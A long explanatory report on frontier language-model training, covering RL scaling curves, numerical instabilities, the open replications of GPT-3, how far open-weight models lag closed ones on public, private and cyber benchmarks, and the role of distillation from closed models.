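R₀ is the starting level, A the ceiling, M the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness. For ScaleRL, the paper's recommended recipe, A was 0.61, M about 2,500 chip-hours and B 1.92 on the 8-billion-parameter model. With these values, the model makes 90 percent of its possible gain in 8,000 chip-hours and 97 percent in 16,000.

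The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours. By then the software was cutting off more than 10 percent of answers for being too long, which left fewer useful answers in each batch. Computing the output logits in FP32 in both engines let the run continue to about 6,000 chip-hours, and switching to CISPO allowed about 7,000. With the best choices combined, the 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 chip-hours without instability. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

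These problems appeared with longer training while the model stayed the same size. The larger model, Scout, had less trouble with overlong answers. The software cut off fewer than 2 percent of answers in Scout's run, compared with as many as 7 percent in the smaller model's largest run. Scout also overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its ceiling was 0.71. Reinforcement learning can partly make up for a model's smaller size, but the larger model gained more from it in this comparison.

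The curve is less useful early in a run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the ceiling usually appears only after more compute than most groups can afford. It therefore also tests a simpler rule, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both rules fitted the existing data almost perfectly. They also gave reliable predictions up to twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores, but their predictions for coding and planning were more erratic. The simpler rule can't hold indefinitely, since scores can't exceed 100 percent.

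Khatri and colleagues also tested their predictions over only a small range, a factor of two in compute for the small model and just under three for Scout. They report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. A jump that large goes well beyond the range in which anyone has checked these curves.

Large clusters also add a bias that a small experiment would hardly show. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that if a chip fails while the model is writing an answer, starting that answer again favors short answers. They are more likely to finish before the next failure, so the completed set contains too many of them and the model learns to write less. With one failure an hour on average, an answer that takes 6 minutes has a 90 percent chance of finishing without interruption, and one that takes an hour has a 37 percent chance. DeepSeek avoids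 the bias by saving every token as soon as the model produces it and, after a failure, continuing from the last saved token.

### Whether the list of problems ends

The unnamed practitioner in Dwarkesh's notes expects each new scale to bring new failures, because numerical errors alone can arise in so many ways. He also warned about "compute multipliers", changes that each give the same result for less compute, which labs collect and combine in their next large run. Each change may contain a bug that introduces a small bias, and these biases can accumulate, so he stressed the need for a disciplined process for combining the changes. Going from 10 changes to 20 also raises the number of pairs that could interact from 45 to 190.

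He also doubted that AI would soon take over kernel writing, noting that even Nvidia's engineers needed a long time to optimize kernels for the company's Blackwell chips. Others argue that kernel writing suits reinforcement learning because speed is easy to measure. But kernels must also be checked for correctness, since the faulty FlashAttention routines were fast and raised no error.

One reason to think the list of problems is finite is that Dwarkesh's own notes reduce most of the failures to two causes, broken causality and bias. Biased rounding errors, which consistently go in one direction, explain the failures in both versions of FlashAttention. A lab that checks its long sums for this kind of error can catch it in places where nobody has reported it before. In ScaleRL, a fixed recipe ran for 100,000 chip-hours without a new kind of failure, which also supports this view.

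Both views can be right, since a few causes can produce trouble in many places. For a lab planning a larger run, it matters more whether the new trouble comes from size or from new designs. Muon's conflict with sharding and the amplification in hyper-connections came from new designs, and a lab could have avoided them by keeping its old ones. It is harder to tell what caused DeepSeek's spikes, because V4-Pro was larger than its predecessor and also had a different optimizer, attention and layer connections. To separate the effects of size and design, a lab would have to train a much larger model with an unchanged recipe, without any of the improvements it had found since.

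## How hard was it to reproduce earlier frontier models?

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release its weights or training software. Three groups then trained open counterparts and published what went wrong, which makes GPT-3 the best-documented case of outsiders following a frontier lab. The case is dated, since V4-Pro's pre-training took about 30 times as many operations as GPT-3's.

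EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, released GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Meta presented OPT-175B that May, and the BigScience collaboration finished training BLOOM in July.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 20 billion | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 472 billion | 300 billion | 350 billion |
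| Operations by the 6ND rule | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.6 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Nvidia chips | V100, number not published | 96 A100s | 992 A100s | 384 A100s |
| Who could download the weights | nobody | anyone | researchers, on request | anyone |

### Twelve servers at EleutherAI

EleutherAI wanted to replicate GPT-3 but had only twelve servers with eight chips each. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that searching for good settings at full size was impractical, so EleutherAI took most of them from OpenAI's paper. OpenAI had listed learning rates of 0.0001 for a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.00006 for GPT-3 itself, and EleutherAI interpolated between them for its 20-billion-parameter model. The paper prints the result as 0.0000097, which is outside that range and almost certainly a misprint for 0.000097, so anyone who copied it would have trained with a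 tenth of the intended learning rate.

The team also made a coding mistake that gave the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separate normalization steps instead of a shared one. By the time anyone noticed, the run had gone too far to restart. In later tests on small models, the mistake made no difference to performance.

The cluster was far too small to train GPT-3. Each chip performed 117 trillion operations per second, so the 96 chips would have needed about 325 days to complete GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³ operations, even with no faults. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state would have filled nearly three quarters of the chips' memory before any activations were stored.

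### Two months of restarts at Meta

Meta had ten times as many chips. Its researchers set out to roughly match GPT-3's size and performance, and they released the code and a logbook of the run (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). The logbook is 114 pages long, according to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*.

Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers in all, although the job used only about 124 at a time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software restarted the job automatically at least 70 more times, based on the difference between the number of servers replaced and the number of manual restarts.

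That makes about 105 restarts in the 63 days between the start and end dates, or one every 14 hours. The run averaged about 14,000 chip-hours between interruptions, compared with 50,700 for Llama 3.

Lockwood also estimates that the job was running only 52 to 59 percent of the time. At the measured speed, the training needed about 33 days of computing, but it took 63 calendar days by the logbook's dates, or 56 according to Susan Zhang, one of the engineers. If hardware failures had caused all the lost time, each would have stopped the job for five to seven hours. Mathematical problems must have caused some of it, but recovery was clearly slow.

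The main mathematical problem was that the loss kept diverging. The team kept the run going by lowering the learning rate by hand and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, so the learning rate followed an improvised schedule instead of the smooth decline they had planned.

The engineers chose their restart points partly by watching the loss scale, a factor that keeps small gradients from being lost in the FP16 format. FP16 rounds anything smaller than about 0.00000003 to zero, which would erase many gradients. The software therefore multiplies the loss by the loss scale, which multiplies every gradient by the same amount, and divides the gradients by it before the update. With a loss scale of 65,536, a gradient of 0.00000001 becomes about 0.0007, which FP16 can represent. But FP16 can't store numbers above 65,504, so if a scaled gradient exceeds that limit, the software skips the update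 and lowers the loss scale.

When OPT's loss diverged, the loss-scaling factor tended to crash towards zero while the activations in the last layer surged. The factor is meant to enlarge the gradients, but shrinks them when it falls below 1. The team therefore looked for checkpoints to restart from where the factor was still at least 1 and the activations would settle down afterwards.

They also tried other fixes during the run. Early on, they lowered the limit on the overall size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They replaced AdamW with plain SGD, but learning soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scale helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. A newer version of NVIDIA's Megatron software reduced the growth of the activations and made training faster.

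None of these remedies required a new technique. Meta may have caused some of the trouble by departing from GPT-3's settings. Its highest learning rate was 0.00012, twice OpenAI's, and its batches were about a third smaller. Wortsman's experiments suggest that larger models diverge at lower learning rates, which would make Meta's higher rate risky. But nobody reran OPT at OpenAI's rate, so this explanation remains a guess.

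In tests without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on 3. On the other 3, which had very small test sets, both model families gave erratic results. With examples in the prompt, OPT did worse than GPT-3 on average. Practitioners complained that it was much worse than GPT-3 in actual use, which the benchmark scores didn't show.

### A failed rehearsal for BLOOM

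BigScience had its worst trouble before the main run, when it spent several months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls this effort a complete failure because the loss kept diverging. The teams behind Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed training software had meanwhile trained a 530-billion-parameter model and advised against FP16.

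For BLOOM itself, BigScience used A100 chips, which support BF16, a number format with a larger range than FP16. For example, multiplying 300 by 300 overflows in FP16 but not in BF16. BF16 rounds more coarsely, so a DeepSpeed developer wrote an optimizer that added up the gradients in FP32 to keep rounding errors from accumulating.

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *BLOOM* that an extra normalization step after the embedding layer had made their 104-billion-parameter rehearsal model more stable. They kept the step for the final model, although their experiments showed that it made models worse at tasks without worked examples. They later suspected that BF16 alone might have been enough to keep training stable.

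BLOOM's main run went smoothly, with one or two chip failures a week and a single loss spike. It averaged 32,000 to 65,000 chip-hours between failures, two to five times as many as OPT. Four spare servers were available to replace failed ones. By the 6ND rule, BLOOM needed 17 percent more operations than OPT, but it used only 1.08 million chip-hours, while OPT's chips were occupied for 1.3 to 1.5 million.

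It is less clear how closely BLOOM matched GPT-3. BLOOM was similar in size and design, but not an exact reproduction. Its training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, so English tests measure only part of what BigScience was trying to achieve.

### Chips or experts?

All three groups needed computing power and people who could keep a training run going. To find out which was scarcer, Ben Cottier studied nine language models, including GPT-3, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Seven of them met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a dense model trained with at least 10²³ operations. GPT-NeoX-20B was trained with fewer.

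Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main barrier, followed by expertise. He estimated that compute made up 87 percent of the combined cost of compute and salaries, with a 90 percent interval of 64 to 98 percent. This figure measures spending, not difficulty. It leaves out the cost of finding and recruiting people who can debug such a run, and a group that can't hire them spends nothing on their salaries but also fails to produce a model.

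His other estimates compare GPT-3 with Meta's attempt:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute cost including trials | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The GPT-3 costs are especially uncertain. Cottier's 90 percent interval for the total runs from $15 million to $130 million. In both projects, the final training run made up less than a third of the estimated compute cost.

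Cottier also estimated how far money could replace skill. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3 by May 2022. With about $10 million, four people would have been enough if they had two years of combined full-time experience with models of at least a billion parameters. The larger budget would let them fail more often, use their chips less efficiently and rent computers at cloud prices. His intervals for the two budgets overlap, and the estimates rest on a simple model and a few cases, so they are only a rough guide. Still, they agree with the experience of OPT, whose engineers got past most of their problems by using more computing time.

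EleutherAI is the hardest case to interpret. Cottier counted the project as an attempt to replicate GPT-3 that failed for lack of chips. A participant replied that the group had stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice, which would make the project weaker evidence that compute was a barrier. But the group had only 96 chips, so it had little choice about stopping there.

The project also doesn't show whether the group had enough skill for a larger run. Sid Black, its main contributor, told Cottier there was a 40 to 50 percent chance that EleutherAI had the necessary talent and lacked only the compute. Cottier thought this was too optimistic, because a full-size run would probably have caused unforeseen problems.

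Cottier first classified OPT, which came out 23 months after GPT-3, as a successful replication. After readers passed on the practitioners' complaints, he wrote that he probably wouldn't do so again. If OPT doesn't count, none of the three projects clearly matched GPT-3 in 2022, though two of them trained models of the same size.

### Why it is cheaper to go second

OpenAI had to spend millions of dollars on GPT-3 without knowing how useful a model of that size would be. Later developers could learn this from the GPT-3 paper. Rethink Priorities found that this knowledge was the main thing Google and its sister lab DeepMind lacked, since both already had the chips, data and engineers. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Smaller groups had also read the paper, but they lacked the chips.

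Later developers can also copy settings and software. OpenAI didn't release the code it used to split GPT-3 across chips, but by 2021 NVIDIA had published methods and code for training models of that size. All three groups used parts of Megatron, and EleutherAI and BigScience also used DeepSpeed.

BigScience also got personal help. According to Hugging Face, DeepSpeed's developers spent many weeks on the project, NVIDIA's team answered numerous questions, and the PyTorch team fixed bugs. BigScience therefore learned much of what papers leave out by talking to people who had trained a larger model, and a group without such contacts would have had a harder time.

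Meta AI hoped that OPT's notes and logbook would give newcomers some of this knowledge, but documentation can't keep hardware from breaking. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on open models with up to 40 billion parameters, cites the logbook and describes hardware failures during Salamandra's training. The team had started training on a brand-new cluster, which made faulty chips more likely.

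Better chips account for much of the fall in cost. The A100 has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, 2.5 times as fast as the V100 that OpenAI used, and its 80-gigabyte version has more than twice the memory. Cloud companies charged similar prices for the two chips. The A100 also added support for BF16, which helped to solve a mathematical problem. But a lab has to know which features to use. Meta also trained OPT on A100s but kept the weights in FP16.

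Later discoveries can reduce the compute needed to match an earlier model. In March 2022, DeepMind showed that large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Cottier calculated that a model with about 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if it trained on about a trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that takes 0.9 × 10²³ operations, less than a third of GPT-3's total and about 1.6 times what EleutherAI had already used for GPT-NeoX-20B. A group without enough compute to reproduce GPT-3's original training might therefore have matched its capability by training a smaller model on more text, provided it could find enough good text.

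### Could ten people retrain GPT-4?

In their 2025 conversation about GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, which had originally taken hundreds. If that is right, most of the original effort went into finding out what to do, which the company doesn't have to repeat. OPT's smaller core team is consistent with this.

The estimate of five to ten people is for a team at OpenAI that would start with the company's own code, data and cluster, including the improvements made for GPT-4.5. It doesn't count the other employees who would keep the machines running. An outside lab would have to hire people for that work or find partners to do it.

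Hugging Face assigned just over half a dozen full-time employees to training BLOOM, but hundreds of people contributed to the project. Working groups assembled the training text from 498 datasets, and the operators of a French public supercomputer supplied the chips and administered the system.

Outsiders would also have less to copy from GPT-4 than they had from GPT-3. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method from its 2023 report on GPT-4, so outsiders couldn't interpolate between published settings as EleutherAI did with GPT-3's.

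The data may be the hardest part to replace, because an outside lab can rent the chips and download the training software but has to rediscover how to choose and mix the text. Cottier didn't consider data a serious obstacle to replicating GPT-3, since collecting the raw text would have cost only about $660,000, but a low price doesn't guarantee the same quality. Black and colleagues call the training data the biggest known unknown in their comparison with GPT-3, and Zhang's team suspected that PaLM did better than other models mainly because its text was better and more varied.

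## Which frontier models can open labs reproduce now?

On general benchmarks, the best open-weight models now match closed models that came out three or four months earlier. On unpublished tests and long tasks, such as attacking a simulated company network, they are about seven or eight months behind. Fully open projects, which also publish their data, are much further behind.

### How to count the months

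*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. The lag is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the open-weight model and the day the open-weight model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

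The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes open models look better.

Epoch AI instead averages over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for chance, it repeatedly redraws the benchmark scores at random and recalculates the index. The open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

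This rule is generous enough that Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, could count as level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, with a score of 151.6 against 153.7. The average lag was four months under this rule, and six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

An open model can also be only a short time behind closed models but score far below the best one, because the best closed score rises in jumps. Suppose closed labs release a model scoring 110 on 1 May and one scoring 130 on 20 May. An open model that scores 102 on 1 June is one month behind but 28 points below the best. In Epoch's data the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Using another index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026)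 found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already scored 60 by then.

### Tests the developers had not seen

Epoch warns that its figure may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Tuning a model for public benchmarks can raise its scores on them without improving it equally at other work.

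The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tried to avoid this problem when it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two whose tasks are not public. Its method treats models like students taking an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and

chance that model i solves task j = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

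where σ is the same function that many routers use to turn a number into a value between 0 and 1. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

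This put V4-Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. The benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report suggest a lag of only two months, according to CAISI, though *DeepSeek-V4* itself estimates three to six months for reasoning. The individual scores, in percent, show where the difference comes from:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97 | 100 |
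| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench, non-public (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 32 | 71 |

V4-Pro comes close on the well-known tests in the first three rows and falls far behind on the others. CAISI ran the model on rented chips and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the gaps.

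*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and got as far on the 32-step attack as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI can't tell whether models get stuck on the long attack because they lack a hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

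Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's index, but it did much worse on hacking tests a few days earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. On the long network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest closed models reached step 28.5.

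Other differences favour open models. AISI compared models at equal numbers of tokens, but at list prices a full attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so the price of one attempt with Opus would buy about 71 with V4-Pro. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and tool-using tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which had attracted wide attention in early 2025.

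Later in 2026, Epoch found longer lags on narrower skills, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists. The estimates together are:

| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general index, from 2023 | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4-Pro, five subject areas | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general index, from January 2026 | 4 (6 under the strict rule) |
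| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | understanding photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

The estimates disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew from three months to four, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking shrank from the 6–10 months it had measured through most of 2025. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models could soon be nine months behind. A month later, Raschka still put the best Chinese models three months behind.

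All these figures compare public releases. A closed lab may have had a better model for months before releasing it, or may never release it, so open labs' lag behind what closed labs can build is longer by an unknown amount.

### Who trains open models

The open labs differ enormously in resources and how much they publish. If the table doesn't list a developer's token count, the last column gives the operations per trillion training tokens.

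| Model | Developer | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations by the 6ND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ per trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 0.2 × 10²⁴ per trillion tokens |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | 2025 | 309 billion | 15 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
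| Trinity Large | Arcee | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus | Swiss universities | 2025 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| OLMo 3 | Ai2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 32B | Marin, led from Stanford | 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The strongest open models come from well-funded companies. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as having 896 experts per layer, 16 of which are used for each token. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice V4-Pro's total. Moonshot published the weights and a technical report. According to TechInformed, the licence lets anyone use and modify the model, but some companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement. Mistral, a French company, trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia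 H200 chips. It released the weights under a permissive licence but published much less about the training than DeepSeek does.

Arcee is a small company by comparison. It says its whole Trinity family cost about $20 million, including salaries, which is a tenth of what Epoch estimates for pre-training GPT-4.5 alone. Arcee is also unusually candid in its report about the failed first attempts at Trinity Large.

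A modest cluster can now train a very large model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, built for a South Korean government programme. Its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, that allows about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is a third of V4-Pro's total, so the same chips would take about seven months to train V4-Pro. At the failure rate of Meta's Muse Wonder runs, a 512-chip job would stop about once every four days, so it would not need the elaborate recovery software that Meta built for Prometheus.

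The fully open projects publish the most and have the weakest models of the three groups. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, releases OLMo's training text, code and intermediate checkpoints, so others can repeat parts of a run or check what the model learned from. Marin goes further and posts its experiments while they are running, including those that fail. Apertus comes with its data pipeline as well as its weights. None of these models competed with the frontier models of 2025. But another group could try to reproduce them exactly, which is impossible for V4-Pro or K3 because their training text isn't public.

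### How a fix travels

A remedy that one lab publishes can appear in another lab's largest model within a year or two. V4's clamping follows an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, eight months before V4. *DeepSeek-V4* credits the Muon optimizer to the researchers who introduced it in 2024 and to a 2025 Moonshot paper that scaled it to larger models. The fixed routing in V4's first layers comes from a 2021 method, and V4's parallel streams come from ByteDance's hyper-connections. DeepSeek in turn published its own corrections, including Anticipatory Routing and the constraint on the mixing matrices.

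The Korean team benefited in the same way. *A.X K2 Technical Report* says that Moonshot's published findings informed the team's choice of 64 attention heads, which makes the model cheaper to run. Without those findings, the team would have had to compare several versions of the model itself, on chips it needed for the main run.

The Marin project shows that a published remedy can also rescue a run in progress. Its 32-billion-parameter model suffered repeated loss spikes in 2025. The developers first tried to repair the optimizer's state, but the spikes stopped only after they switched the half-trained model to a design with QK-norm. QK-norm was more than two years old by then, so Marin lost time to the problem but didn't have to invent a solution.

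OpenAI's clamping became public because it changes the calculation inside each expert, so anyone who runs the model needs to know about it. Releasing weights therefore exposes everything a model needs to produce an answer. But outsiders won't learn about methods that act only during training, such as Anticipatory Routing, a loss penalty or a learning-rate schedule, unless the lab describes them.

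Closed labs disclose neither kind for most of their models. They can read every report from DeepSeek and Moonshot and adopt what they like, while open labs learn little in return. Publishing therefore helps open labs catch up with each other more than with closed labs.

### What stays private

Training data is the largest omission, even in the best reports from open-weight labs. Other labs can't tell from these reports which pages the developers discarded, how often the developers repeated the good ones, or how much text they generated with other models. These choices affect every later result, and a lab can test them only by training models.

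Labs also rarely publish their failed experiments. If a lab tests 20 changes to its training recipe and publishes only the three that worked, another lab can copy those three but may waste computing time retesting some of the other 17. Arcee and Marin have published failed experiments, as has Hugging Face in its training handbook.

NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect have released parts of their cluster software, enough to run jobs on hundreds or a few thousand chips. Meta has described how its Prometheus cluster keeps training through faults, but a description is much less useful than tested code. A group that suddenly got 100,000 chips would have to write or buy software that does this and find its bugs at full scale.

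### Learning from a closed model's answers

An open lab may also be able to skip part of the work by training on text that a closed model generated. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model.

Distillation is a standard technique when a lab owns both models. To post-train V4, DeepSeek first made separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained one model to imitate them all. The student writes an answer, and at each token the software compares the two models' probabilities:

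reverse KL = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + …

q is the student's probability for each possible token and p is the teacher's. If there are two tokens, and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1 while the teacher gives both 0.5, the sum is 0.37. The sum is zero when the two agree. Reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole answer, but this method gives a correction at every token, or 10,000 corrections for a 10,000-token answer.

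Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because the developer shares only the finished text and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, not the full probabilities. They can still collect many answers and fine-tune their own model to predict them, or have the closed model grade their model's answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and it attributed about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check the account records. According to Tom's Hardware, many people believe distillation explains much of the Chinese labs' progress, but several of the leading labs deny it. When *Nature* published the paper on R1 in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not trained the model on reasoning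 examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its pre-training text may have contained AI-generated answers.

Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, distillation can't have replaced pre-training. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.1 percent of the text in V4-Pro's run. The lab would still have to train a trillion-parameter model without divergence. But 32 billion tokens would be a lot for post-training, where a small set of well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour considerably.

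The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploiting software. That would make sense if K3 had learned from closed models whose safeguards blocked such requests, because the answers it copied would contain few working exploits. But K3 could also have done badly because it had little practice on such tasks, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

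The closed labs' countermeasures may provide a better test. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is now struggling with such obstacles. If open labs depend heavily on closed models' answers, their lag should grow in models trained after October 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only weeks later, so its short lag is weak evidence either way.

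### Why a gap remains

A shortage of chips is the most obvious explanation for the Chinese labs. Many rented computing power in other Asian countries until the US tightened its rules. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Chinese chips are much slower. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a 4-bit format, and Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 35 × 10¹⁵ in dense workloads. On these figures, replacing 10,000 Rubin chips would take 175,000 from Huawei. A lab with slower chips needs more of them, so it runs into the problems of very large clusters sooner. If both chips broke down as often as those in the Muse Wonder runs, a job on the Nvidia chips would stop about every five hours and one on the Huawei chips about every 16 minutes.

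Yet the compute used for a final run is a poor guide to how good the model is. Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative for the closed models here, make this clear:

| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed, xAI) | July 2025 | 500 × 10²⁴ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (closed, OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 × 10²⁴ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight, Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

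Less than six months after GPT-5, Moonshot came within two points of it using about a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute. Moonshot used less compute even if that estimate is several times too high. This doesn't mean Moonshot could have built such a model first, since later developers can use better methods and may have learned from GPT-5's answers. Compute seems to matter less for reaching an existing model's level than for moving beyond it, which takes many large experiments that mostly fail.

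Access to plenty of chips evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will reach the frontier. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and faces no export controls, yet by Raschka's December count its open-weight model, Ergo, was almost three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may, however, have given the project only a small share of its chips.

Unpublished engineering must account for some of the gap, though probably less than the strong form of the claim about scale suggests. DeepSeek and Moonshot have finished training models with 1.6 and 2.8 trillion parameters, respectively, so training at that size doesn't require secret stability methods. Closed labs may know how to get more out of each chip or how to train at ten times that scale, but nobody outside them can tell whether a run that large would need fixes that no open lab has found.

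The Apertus run is the best evidence that data and design matter. By the 6ND rule, it used slightly more operations than Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5, but K2.5 is far more capable. Apertus is dense, whereas K2.5 stores its knowledge in many more parameters. The Apertus developers also left out text whose owners had objected to AI training, and did much less reinforcement learning. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it rules out compute as the reason for the difference in capability.

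Weaker post-training best fits the pattern of CAISI's scores. V4-Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 on exam questions but falls further behind on unfamiliar puzzles and long, multi-step tasks. Models learn such tasks largely through reinforcement learning, which needs realistic practice environments, reliable graders and a lot of computing time. Closed labs also see how millions of customers use their models for this kind of work. However, a weaker pre-trained model could produce the same pattern, because reinforcement learning can only build on what a model already gets right some of the time.

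An experiment could settle how much each stage contributes by comparing the closed and open models before post-training, then again after both receive the same post-training. Only closed labs could run it, because they don't release versions of their models from before post-training.

Closed labs also no longer disclose how much compute they use for training. Epoch's table has no compute figure for three closed models from 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are about 7 and 50 times V4-Pro's total training compute, respectively, and nothing published shows whether the newest closed models fall within that range. An open lab that wanted to repeat one of those training runs, rather than match its results with a smaller model, wouldn't know how large a cluster to build.
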